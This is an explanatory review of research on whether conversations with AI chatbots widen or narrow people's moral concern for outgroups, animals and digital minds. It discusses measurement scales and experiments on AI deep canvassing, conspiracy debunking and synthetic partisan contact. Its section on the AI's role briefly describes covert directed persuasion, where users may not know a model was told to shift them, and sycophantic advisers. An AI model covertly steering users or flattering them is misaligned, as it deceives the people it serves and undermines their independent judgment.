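# Whether AI-assisted moral reflection widens or narrows human concern

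## What would it mean for AI to widen or narrow human concern?

AI-assisted moral reflection means using an AI system to think through a question of right and wrong, such as what a rich country owes to refugees or whether it is acceptable to eat fish. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from text and can hold a conversation, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people already bring moral questions to these models, and some writers propose using them deliberately to aid moral reflection. Such conversations could change which beings a person cares about. They could lead people to take seriously a group they had ignored, confirm what each person already thinks, or bring everyone's judgments closer together. These outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because "concern" can mean several things.

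### Boundary and weight

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person counts for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer introduced the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People usually describe concern as having spread over history from relatives and tribe to nation, then to humanity and, for some people, to every creature that can suffer. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise says that a being has moral status when there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Kant, by contrast, opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it made people crueller to one another, so his reasoning supports treating a dog decently without including it in the moral circle.

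Most people's moral concern has both a boundary (who counts at all) and a weight (how much each one counts). Someone can believe that a cow's pain counts, but much less than a neighbour's. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, call these two dimensions breadth and depth. In early psychological studies, participants marked only the boundary, by circling the beings they included or crossing out the ones they did not. Concern widens when a person counts more kinds of beings or gives more weight to a group they had undervalued, and it narrows when either the range of beings or the weight falls.

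The boundary of a person's moral concern can expand while the weight they give to a group within it falls. After a long conversation about ecology, a man might believe for the first time that bees matter a little, but also that refugees matter less than he used to think. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* describes a similar pattern in history. In many regions, concern for the dead, especially ancestors, shrank over the same centuries in which other groups gained concern. The essay also notes that no obvious measure of distance puts all beings in a single order, so "further out" is partly a figure of speech.

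### How researchers measure concern

The most direct instrument is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper. Participants sort thirty entities into four zones. The inner circle, worth 3 points, is for those who deserve the highest concern and for whose treatment the participant feels personally responsible. The outer circle is worth 2 points and the fringes 1. Anything outside the boundary gets 0, meaning that the participant considers concern for it "extreme or nonsensical". Totals run from 0 to 90.

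The thirty entities fall into ten categories of three: family and friends, ingroup, outgroup, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, high-sentience animals, low-sentience animals, plants and the environment. The outgroup, meaning people someone sees as "them", consists of a foreign citizen, a person of a different religion and a supporter of the opposing political party. The low-sentience animals are a fish, a chicken and a bee. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports the average score for each category among American adults. Family and friends scored 2.90 out of 3, the ingroup 2.06, the outgroup 1.54, high-sentience animals 1.30, plants 1.05 and villains 0.46. A conversation with an AI has much more room to raise concern for chickens than for family, which is already near the maximum.

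Cohen's d, a common unit for the size of an experimental effect, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the first 2016 study, the average total on the scale was 44.21 and the standard deviation was 12.30. Suppose that a group who had talked with an AI averaged 50.36, a comparison group averaged 44.21, and both had that same standard deviation. The difference of 6.15, divided by 12.30, gives a d of 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here, a medium effect is equivalent to the average participant moving about six of the thirty entities one zone inward, and a small effect is equivalent to moving two or three.

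Neither d nor the total shows which entities moved. If the man with the bees and the refugees gained one point and lost one, his total would stay the same. In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) found that more than a third of 985 participants across three studies valued nature over human outgroups, yet had the same total concern as people with the opposite priorities. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, checked the pattern in much larger surveys, including nationally representative samples with about 640,000 respondents. At least 25% valued nature over humans and about 35% did the reverse, but the team found no consistent evidence that caring about nature comes at the expense of caring about people. The swap is therefore avoidable, but the possibility of it is still a reason to distrust any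 study of AI and moral concern that reports only a total.

One alternative is to measure the gap between people's concern for those near to them and those far away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction...*, had 301 Chinese participants place eighteen kinds of people in the four zones, then subtracted each participant's average concern for the fringes from their average for the inner circle. A smaller gap can come from either caring more about the fringes or caring less about people like one's mother, so the two averages need to be reported separately. In this sample, the differences between participants lay almost entirely in their concern for the fringes. The gap correlated at −0.89 with concern for the fringe groups and only 0.19 with concern for the inner circle (1 or −1 is a perfect correlation, and 0 is none).

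Another way to measure concern is to have people divide a fixed budget. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, asked participants to divide "moral units" among sixteen circles, running from immediate family to all things in existence. Because the supply was fixed, giving units to fish meant giving fewer to others, so total concern could not grow. The team saw this problem and repeated the study with unlimited units. Conservatives still gave humans a larger share than liberals did, though the link with ideology was weaker, and the two groups did not differ in the total they gave. Han and Graham, in *Going in, moral, circles*, used the same sixteen circles but asked only where a person's circle ends. This doesn't measure how much concern goes to each being inside the circle, so a student who picks "all mammals" may still care very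 little about a mouse.

Wording also affects how much concern people express. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people who decided whom to exclude ended up with larger moral circles than people who decided whom to include. Comparing animals with humans also produced more concern than comparing humans with animals. A chatbot's choice of opening question can probably have similar effects. Scores also drift without any intervention. The short form of the scale was only moderately stable when the same people took it again five weeks later. Researchers running a before-and-after study without a comparison group could easily mistake that drift for an effect of the AI.

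Experiments on AI conversations seldom use any of these scales. Many use a feeling thermometer, a single question about how warm a person feels towards a group, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). It is quick and works for almost any group, but how warm people feel towards a group can differ from how much moral weight they give it. For example, a voter can feel cold towards prisoners but insist that no guard may beat them, and many people feel warm towards pigs but still eat pork.

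Prejudice scales give steadier results because researchers average each participant's ratings of several statements about a group. But the scales cover only that group, so a loss of concern for another group could go unnoticed. They also measure hostility, and someone who has never thought about a distant people may show none toward them.

Support for a policy, such as admitting more refugees or banning cages for hens, is closer to something that affects the group, but it depends on what people think the policy would do. The essay on moral circles gives the example of Susan, who thinks animals' interests matter but supports factory farming because she believes any existence is better for an animal than none. She may be badly wrong about what is good for a chicken, but on most definitions the chicken is still inside her moral circle.

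Behaviour, such as a donation, has the advantage of requiring some sacrifice, but it is also ambiguous, as two more characters in the essay show. John thinks animals do not matter but is a vegan because he accepts Kant's argument that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals do matter but finds it too much effort to change how she eats. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would put animals in John's circle and leave them out of Mary's, which is wrong in both cases if the question is whose interests they count. A donation also depends on whether the giver trusts the charity and has money to spare.

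The Moral Expansiveness Scale has this problem too. As the essay notes, its zones combine what an entity deserves, what the participant is obliged to do for it and how responsible the participant feels. Scores are only weakly linked to sacrifice. In the 2018 study, the full scale correlated at 0.24 with willingness to die to save others, which was measured with a hypothetical question about an evil dictator.

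### Two reasons for leaving a group out

Suppose a woman gives fish a zero on the questionnaire. She could have either of two reasons, and each calls for a different conversation. She may think that fish cannot feel pain. This is belief-based exclusion, which means leaving a group out because of a factual belief about it. An AI that showed her good evidence of fish pain might change her answer without changing her values. Or she may accept that fish feel pain but give that pain little or no weight. This is weight-based exclusion, and more facts about fish will not change it.

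*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people prioritise humans over animals only because they think animals have lesser mental capacities. Across six studies, 2,217 participants judged which of two individuals in urgent need should be helped first. One study compared chimpanzees with mentally impaired humans and varied the mental capacities of each. Most participants put the human first even when the animal had equal or greater capacities, so a low opinion of animal minds cannot be the whole explanation. Such opinions do contribute, because participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities when everything else was equal. *The moral standing of animals* similarly reports that people value some species less than others even after the analysis accounts for their beliefs about intelligence and sentience.

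These choices are an imperfect measure of worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of someone's reasons to help it. Parents have special duties to their own child, for example, but that does not make other children worth less. Many participants in *Humans first* thought that every species should put its own members first, which looks more like loyalty than contempt for chimpanzees. Others did treat humans as more valuable in an absolute sense. Some of what looks like weight-based exclusion is therefore partiality, which is compatible with giving everyone else real weight.

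People may also hold a belief about animals because it is convenient. Caviola and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily deny that animals can suffer when they class them as food than when they class them as pets. If an AI corrected such a belief, the person might soon adopt another convenient one.

Beliefs about human groups are even harder to separate from feelings toward them. A large literature on "infrahumanization" holds that people see outgroups as less human, denying them emotions such as remorse that most people regard as uniquely human. That would be a false belief about other minds. But remorse is also an emotion that kind people feel, so the participants in those studies may simply have liked their own group better. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, collected 152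 studies and had a large sample of people rate the emotions used in them. In 79.6% of the studies, the "uniquely human" emotions were also the kinder ones. Specialists have had this much trouble telling a belief about a group from dislike of it, so a short survey after a chat with an AI is unlikely to succeed.

### What the AI is doing in the conversation

"Talking to an AI" covers several roles, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

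In directed persuasion, someone has told the model to move a person towards a particular view, and the person may not know this. Experiments of this kind show how far a conversation can shift an attitude. They show little about what the same model would do without the instruction, and an operator can reverse the direction of persuasion by changing a sentence in it.

An AI adviser answers a user's question, often with a recommendation and reasons. The user may weigh the reasons, or may defer, adopting the advice because of its source. Advisers can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm users and their actions more than the case warrants.

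A model can also imitate a member of an outgroup, such as a refugee or a voter for the other party, so the user can have a conversation without meeting a real member of that group. The effect on the user's concern then depends heavily on how closely the imitation resembles real members.

In AI mediation, a model summarises a group's discussion, moderates it, or drafts a statement that most participants could accept. The circle of concern that may widen or narrow is then partly the group's, and beings who cannot take part depend on someone else to bring them up.

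Last, a model can ask open-ended questions and recommend nothing, which is perhaps closest to what the word "reflection" suggests. This role is not neutral, because using "include" or "exclude" in a question can greatly change the answer. In practice the roles overlap. For example, an adviser that follows an instruction the user cannot see is also a persuader.

### Two users and one formula

A small calculation separates the possible outcomes. Suppose that a person's concern for some group is a number from 0 to 100, and that after a conversation

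new view = (1 − w) × old view + w × advice

where w is the weight the person gives to the advice. At w = 0 they ignore it and at w = 1 they adopt it outright. Take two users, one at 30 and the other at 70, and set w at 0.3 for both. The figures are an illustration of the logic, not a finding about any real system.

| Advice | First user | Second user | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
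| 60 to both | 39 | 67 | 53 | 28 |
| 40 to both | 33 | 61 | 47 | 28 |
| 20 to the first, 80 to the second | 27 | 73 | 50 | 46 |

Shared advice of 60 widens concern on average and shared advice of 40 narrows it, but both make the two users more alike by the same amount. Under the formula, when both users hear the same advice, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − w) times its old size, here from 40 to 28, whatever the advice is. The average moves towards the advice, so it rises if the advice is above 50 and falls if it is below. Homogenization, a fall in the variety of judgments across a population, is therefore separate from widening, and evidence that AI advice makes people agree more would not show whether their concern had widened or narrowed.

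In the last row, each user hears an exaggerated version of their own opinion, so the two end up further apart while the average stays the same. A study that reported only the average would find no effect. If the advice simply repeated each user's own number, 30 to one and 70 to the other, neither number would change. Both people might become more confident in their opinions, but the formula doesn't measure confidence.

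Averages can mislead in the "wider" row too. The second of the two users started at 70, heard 60 and dropped to 67, so that person now cares less about the group than before, even though the case counts as widening. The arithmetic also cannot establish whether a higher number would be an improvement.

Real conversations are more complicated than this in at least two ways. People may give less weight to advice that is far from their own view, so w would differ between users and the gap might not shrink so neatly. A w of 0.3 could also mean either that the user found a good argument in the advice or that they simply trusted the machine.

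## Can a conversation with AI reduce the exclusion of other groups of people?

Experiments so far suggest that a conversation with AI can reduce the exclusion of other groups, but usually only slightly and often not for long. In most of them, American adults talked with a model for a few minutes about immigrants, transgender people, Jews or supporters of the opposing party. Afterwards, they were a little less hostile to the group than people in a comparison condition. The main measures were feeling thermometers, prejudice scales and questions about policy, not the Moral Expansiveness Scale. A fall in hostility makes it more likely, but not certain, that a person gives the group's interests more weight.

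### Deep canvassing by people and by AI

Deep canvassing is a method of changing voters' minds about a group that many of them dislike. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks what the voter thinks about a policy and listens without showing disapproval. Then the two exchange stories. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested a version about unauthorized immigrants. Canvassers described an immigrant they knew, or their own experience if they were immigrants, and asked voters to recall a time of need when someone had treated them with compassion. They encouraged voters to say aloud what these stories implied, then corrected common misconceptions and argued for the policy. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

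The theory is that people resist arguments partly to protect their self-image, since giving way means admitting they were wrong. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. A story about one family is harder to argue with. If the canvasser never condemns the voter's opinion, the voter can change it without losing face.

Kalla and Broockman found effects of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations across three field experiments. The effect on attitudes to immigrants lasted at least four months, whereas the effects of most attempts to reduce prejudice wear off within days. But the method takes a lot of labor. The three experiments needed 230 canvassers to talk with 6,869 voters.

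In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model as the canvasser. They randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with it about immigration or to have a conversation with the same structure about smartphones. Both groups chatted with an AI, so the pleasure or novelty of doing so can't explain a difference between them. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group had less anti-immigrant prejudice (d = −0.12) and more support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14) than the smartphone group. If prejudice scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.12 means that the average person in the immigration group was less prejudiced than about 55% of the smartphone group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

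This doesn't mean the AI did better than the human canvassers. The canvassers' figure of 0.08 averages surveys taken from days to months later, and it includes voters who opened the door but refused to talk. Among voters who did start the conversation, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.12.

Five weeks after the AI conversations, in the middle of the 2024 US election, prejudice in the immigration group was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. It is unclear how much of the initial effect this represents. An earlier abstract of the study, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30–40% of the initial effects remained. If 2.56 points were 40% of the initial effect, that effect would have been 6.4 points. For 6.4 points to equal a d of 0.12, the standard deviation would have to be about 53, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, so the two figures probably come from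 different calculations. Even so, five weeks is a long time for an effect of one short conversation to last.

A more rigid chatbot produced less certain results. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a social media chatbot built to reduce anti-transgender prejudice. The chatbot detected the topic a person raised and sent pre-written messages, including stories about other people's experiences. The estimated effect was positive after statistical adjustment. But more people dropped out of one condition than the other, and when the team allowed for the worst distortion this could have caused, they could not rule out an effect of zero.

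Dropout is a serious problem in these experiments because people who dislike a group may be the first to abandon a conversation about it. The people who remain will then be friendlier than the comparison group, even if the chatbot has changed nobody's mind.

### Tailoring the argument to a person's values

The same problem affects a larger trial on transgender rights, which Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, to act as an expert persuader. Their approach combined the steps of deep canvassing with moral matching, which means presenting a case in terms of values the listener already holds. Moral matching draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity)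 and weigh them differently.

The team surveyed participants about these concerns, then randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to chat with the model or go straight to the final questions. The chats lasted about six exchanges. In one, a participant said that if they were still a manager, they wouldn't hire a transgender person. The chatbot appealed to purity by pointing out that many faiths hold human life sacred, and asked how human dignity might apply to decisions at work.

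Immediately afterwards, the people who had chatted were 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on the 100-point thermometer. They agreed slightly more with statements supporting transgender rights, by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. Their stated willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition, rose more, by 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations. The model had instructions to end by suggesting action, so some of that larger increase may come from participants repeating what they had just read.

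In the chat condition, 12.2% of participants dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those who had no conversation. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways, and the effects held up under most of the adjustments. Under the most pessimistic assumption about who had left, however, the effect on the thermometer could have been as low as −2 points, and only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. The design also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending several minutes on the subject, or of guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, because the comparison group had no conversation.

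A week later, the team could no longer detect a reliable effect. They describe the gains as diminishing, but the estimates are more mixed. In their most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the thermometer effect fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. The effect on agreement with transgender rights barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087. It lost statistical significance because more than half of the participants hadn't returned, which made every estimate much less precise. The trial is therefore good evidence that willingness to act faded, but it doesn't show whether the small change in attitudes did too.

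It is also unclear whether matching the chat to participants' values mattered. The chatbot was not very good at this. Fairness was its main theme in about nine out of ten chats, whatever the participant cared about most. It used both of a participant's top two values in 36% of chats, only one in 48% and neither in 16%. A perfect match was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth right after the chat than no match, but this difference had disappeared a week later.

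Every participant in the chat condition got a chatbot designed to match their values, so the team had no untailored chatbot to compare it with. The well-matched participants also differed from the others, because a chatbot that nearly always talks about fairness will mostly match people who already care about fairness. Those people may find the case for equal rights more convincing whoever makes it. The team adjusted for participants' fairness and care scores, ideology and several other traits, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause. They also cite two recent experiments in which personalised AI messages worked little better than generic ones.

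### Correcting a false belief about a group

Another approach is to change what people believe about a group and see whether their feelings toward it change too. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested this in January 2025. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the results. The team asked 2,432 adults about six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The 1,224 people (about half) who thought at least one theory was more likely true than false went on to the experiment.

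Each participant described their belief and the evidence for it in their own words. One group then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which had instructions to talk them out of it, mostly with facts and without scolding. Two other groups discussed working from home, and one of these then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message made the purpose of the study obvious without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, the message should have worked nearly as well as the conversation about their belief.

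Debunking reduced participants' confidence in their belief by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the chat about working from home (d = 0.64), and by 9.3 points compared with the warning (d = 0.46). That is a large effect for a short conversation, though most people were still far from convinced by the debunking. Average confidence in the debunking group fell from 82% to 67%, and was 70% a month later.

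The effect on prejudice was much weaker. Participants had also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100, and debunking raised this by less than one point on average, which could easily be chance. But among the 266 people who had started below 50, ratings rose by 7.3 points compared with the chat about working from home and by 6.1 compared with the warning. More than three-quarters of the people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory did not rate Jews unfavourably to begin with, and correcting the theory barely changed their ratings.

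Rabb and colleagues infer that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice against Jews. Their experiment supports this only in part. They randomly assigned people to conversations, not to beliefs, so they can't rule out that the conversation improved opinions of Jews in some other way, perhaps because a patient discussion of Jewish history made Jews seem less sinister. And if belief in these theories were the main thing lowering people's opinions of Jews, a 13-point drop in belief should have raised the average opinion by more than a point. Among the hostile minority, though, these beliefs probably did cause some of the exclusion.

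It is uncertain how long the change in favourability lasted. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53% of it remained after a month, based on whether the people who changed most on the day were still the most changed later. A simpler comparison of the randomly assigned groups still showed an effect on belief after a month, but no significant effect on favourability among people who had started out hostile. There were only 266 of these people at the start, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

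The participants also rated ten other groups, including Muslims, Hindus and atheists, but the main results concern only Jews. Analysing the other ratings could show whether becoming warmer toward one group makes people warmer or colder toward others.

### Talking to a stand-in for the other side

In all the experiments above, researchers told the AI which way to shift participants' views. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to contact between groups. Psychologists have long held that friendly contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice, but Democrats and Republicans tend to avoid each other. The team had partisans talk to a chatbot that was instructed to answer as a typical supporter of the other party but was given no particular positions to defend. They ran five studies of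 this "synthetic contact" with 3,960 US partisans.

The first question was whether people would agree to talk at all. In a study of 608 partisans, participants chose repeatedly between discussing immigration with the other side for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period that the computer adjusted until the two options seemed equally bad. They had to go through with their final choice. On average, talking to a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, compared with 5.06 minutes for talking to the AI. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical person was only slightly more reluctant to talk to a human. A minority with a very strong aversion produced most of the difference in averages.

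Next, the team asked 500 partisans to guess the other party's views on six statements about environmentally friendly shopping, then had them talk to the chatbot for ten minutes and guess again. The team also worked out the chatbots' own positions on these statements. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (least favourable to green products) to 5 (most favourable).

| | About Republicans | About Democrats |
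|---|---|---|
| Their real average answer | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's average guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The chatbot's position | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot expressed less concern about green products than real Republicans do, and the Democratic one expressed more than real Democrats do. But Democrats had underestimated Republicans' concern so much that even the exaggerated Republican chatbot was closer to the truth. A Democrat whose estimate started at 2.16 and moved halfway toward the chatbot's position would end up at 2.62, cutting the error from 1.57 to 1.11.

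Republicans had less to gain because their average guess was only 0.19 too low. A Republican who started there and fully adopted the chatbot's position would have ended up 0.43 too high. Republicans' guesses still ended up 0.16 points closer to the truth after the chat, compared with 0.63 for Democrats. One reason is that someone who guesses slightly too low and moves partway toward a chatbot that is too high can land near the right answer. The other is that some Republicans guessed far too high and others far too low, so the typical miss was about 0.70, much larger than the error in the average guess. A person who already had an accurate picture of the other party could have come away with a worse one.

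Participants also became 4.3 points warmer toward the other party (d = 0.37) and slightly cooler toward their own. This study had no comparison group, so the next one added two. Of 679 Democrats, some talked to the Republican chatbot, some debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, and some played the video game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in both other groups. This difference is considerable (d = 0.58), but 29 is still a cold rating.

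The cats-and-dogs chat had no more effect than the video game, so chatting with an AI does not by itself make people more generous to their opponents. *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, a review of AI and the stigma of mental illness, similarly concludes that chatbots reduced stigma when designed to do so, for example by simulating contact with a person who has a mental illness. It warns against assuming that privately confiding in a chatbot has the same effect.

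Lira Luttges and colleagues also looked for a change in behaviour. After five minutes with either an opposing chatbot or the cats-and-dogs one, 1,069 partisans chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about death. Among those who had talked with the opposing chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The increase was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats. Participants had to do what they chose, so this is better evidence than a thermometer rating. However, being slightly more willing to hear from opponents is different from giving their interests more weight.

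Most of the added warmth faded within a week. In the last study, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either the Republican chatbot or the cats-and-dogs one. The Republican chatbot raised warmth by almost 10 points on the day (d = 0.46). A week later the difference was 1 point (d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. Other analyses, including one that pooled this study with a follow-up of the Space Invaders experiment, showed a small lasting effect (d = 0.12 in the pooled data). The effect seemed strongest among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test for that pattern was not significant. None of the studies tested repeated conversations, whose effects might add up or might fade each time.

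The chatbot's group and its opinions can also have separate effects. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue they had chosen. Across 1,983 US adults, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants raised their warmth toward that party by 4.3 points, compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed also narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties, but mainly by making people 2.3 points colder toward their own. Only the agreeing chatbot from the other party made people noticeably warmer toward either party. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later.

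Researchers are also trying other ways to bring an outgroup into a conversation. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes an agent that speaks for an absent group during a discussion. In *Can Conversational AI Loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda and colleagues (2026) had a model describe Latine immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latine and American, or as a separate people.

### Stories or information?

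Costello and colleagues and Lira Luttges and colleagues both searched their transcripts for what changed people's minds and reached different conclusions. In the canvassing study, the best predictor of change was an exchange in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. In the contact studies, information seemed to matter most, especially statements that contradicted the participant's stereotype of the other party. Such statements made up 46% of the opposing chatbots' messages and almost none of the cats-and-dogs chatbot's. The opposing chatbots were not consistently friendlier or more empathetic.

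These findings conflict less than they appear to. Lira Luttges and colleagues had a model score the transcripts for stereotype-breaking content, detail, empathy and friendliness, but not for storytelling, so the analysis did not compare stories with information. The participants' own ratings don't settle the question either. People who found the chatbot informative warmed more, and people who found it empathetic may have too, but the difference between the two links could be due to chance.

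A more basic problem is that neither team randomly assigned what the chatbot would say within a conversation, so participants' replies helped shape what they heard. Someone curious about immigrants may answer the AI's questions at length and hear more stories, while someone hostile may reply in three words and hear none. If the curious person's attitude softens, it might have done so without the stories.

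An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that 100 open-minded people each become 5 points warmer after a conversation, whether or not they hear a story, and 100 closed-minded people don't change at all. The AI tells a story to 80 of the open-minded people and 20 of the closed-minded ones. The 100 people who heard a story warm by 4 points on average, and the 100 who didn't warm by 1. Stories appear to add 3 points, although in this example they have no effect. Researchers can adjust for open-mindedness if they have measured it, but they can't be sure they have measured everything relevant.

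The sequence in the canvassing study is especially open to this explanation because the participant performs one of its steps. Someone who admits to having no experience of immigration may already be less sure of their opinion than someone who claims to know all about it.

Comparing the opposing chatbot with the cats-and-dogs chatbot avoids this problem, since the team assigned those at random. But the two differed in many ways, including that only the opposing chatbot talked about politics and presented itself as a member of a rival party. The experiment therefore shows that something about the opposing chatbot warmed people, but not what it was. Among Democrats who talked with the Republican chatbot, the team tested whether more stereotype-breaking content led to more accurate beliefs and then to more warmth. The estimate was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.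 The results did fit that sequence when the team instead measured how closely the chatbot's messages matched the six survey statements. Neither measure supported this explanation for Republicans, whose gains in accuracy had no relation to their gains in warmth (a correlation of −0.01). They still warmed by about 3.5 points, so correcting false beliefs can hardly be the whole explanation.

Kalla and Broockman tested whether stories matter by randomly varying what human canvassers said to voters about immigrants. Some voters had the full conversation, and others had a version without the exchange of stories, which left only the corrections and arguments. The full version had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, while the version without stories had an effect of 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two was statistically significant. Random assignment makes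 this much stronger evidence for stories than any transcript analysis, though the conversations without stories were also shorter, at 5 minutes instead of 11. In a later experiment on transgender people, voters who watched other people's stories on video changed as much as voters who also exchanged stories with the canvasser. That is encouraging for AI, which has no personal experience of hardship and no immigrant friends to describe.

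AI makes this kind of test much quicker to set up, because changing a chatbot's instructions takes minutes, while retraining canvassers takes weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned models to one of eight strategies, including information, storytelling, deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's moral values. A similar experiment that measured prejudice could directly compare stories with corrections.

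Stories and corrections might work on different obstacles. Democrats in the contact studies were wrong about what Republicans think, and information can correct that. A voter who opposes legal status for immigrants may have the facts roughly right but give immigrants' interests little weight, in which case a story might do more. To test this, researchers would need to measure what people believe about a group and how much weight they give its interests before the conversation, then randomly assign people with each obstacle to hear stories or corrections.

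## Does AI extend concern to animals, digital minds and distant strangers?

Participants in the experiments on immigrants and Republicans already accepted that these groups can suffer. People often object first that a chimpanzee, a shrimp or a person simulated on a computer cannot, so an AI may have to argue about both facts and values. The few experiments on this suggest that a model instructed to argue for animals or digital minds can raise people's stated concern for them, at least when measured in the same survey. Without such instructions, models mostly reproduce conventional attitudes to animals, though some newer ones mention animal welfare more often than older ones do.

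### Chimpanzees and simulated people

In the most direct test, 400 US adults, of whom 397 gave complete answers, rated how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee and how bad it would be to harm a "digital human", a hypothetical future being whose whole body and brain run as an exact simulation on a computer. The scale went from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). Participants also rated each being's intelligence and capacity to suffer.

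Each participant then had four rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued that harming a particular being is as wrong as harming a human. The being was either a chimpanzee or a digital human, chosen at random. At the end, participants saw their original answers and could change them. The table gives average ratings of the being they had discussed.

| | Before | After | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
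| Digital human: how bad to harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital human: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Digital human: intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |
| Chimpanzee: how bad to harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzee: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzee: intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |

These values of d look larger than they would under the definition used so far. Participants disagreed widely about digital humans (the standard deviation was 36 points), so a rise of 12.5 points is only about 0.35 standard deviations. For chimpanzees the figure is 0.17. The researchers instead compared the change in people's ratings with the change among people who had discussed the other being. Changes probably vary less from person to person than ratings do, which makes d larger.

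The average for digital humans rose more than three times as much as the average for chimpanzees, but it also had more room to rise. Chimpanzees started at 83.9, only 16.1 points below the maximum of 100, while digital humans started 55.6 points below it. Both conversations closed between 22% and 23% of the gap. In the formula from the first section, advice of 100 with a weight of 0.225 would produce final averages of 56.9 for digital humans and 87.5 for chimpanzees, almost exactly what happened. The researchers wondered whether people might be more open-minded about digital beings than about animals, perhaps because the subject is new and not yet political. That could be true, but the scale's upper limit is enough to explain these results.

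Beliefs about suffering clearly mattered. Before the conversation, participants thought digital humans would be more intelligent than chimpanzees but much less able to suffer, even though they had just read in the survey that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering as biological ones. Many participants evidently didn't believe this premise, and part of GPT-4o's effect was to get people to accept it.

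The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change, in this case the change in beliefs about suffering. They report that this change accounted for 5.92 points of the effect for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. The labels are probably swapped, since 5.92 is more than the entire 3.7-point rise for chimpanzees. If so, beliefs about suffering account for nearly half of the rise for digital humans and about a sixth of the rise for chimpanzees. That is plausible because most people already accept that chimpanzees suffer, so those who still think harming one is less bad than harming a human probably give chimpanzees less moral weight.

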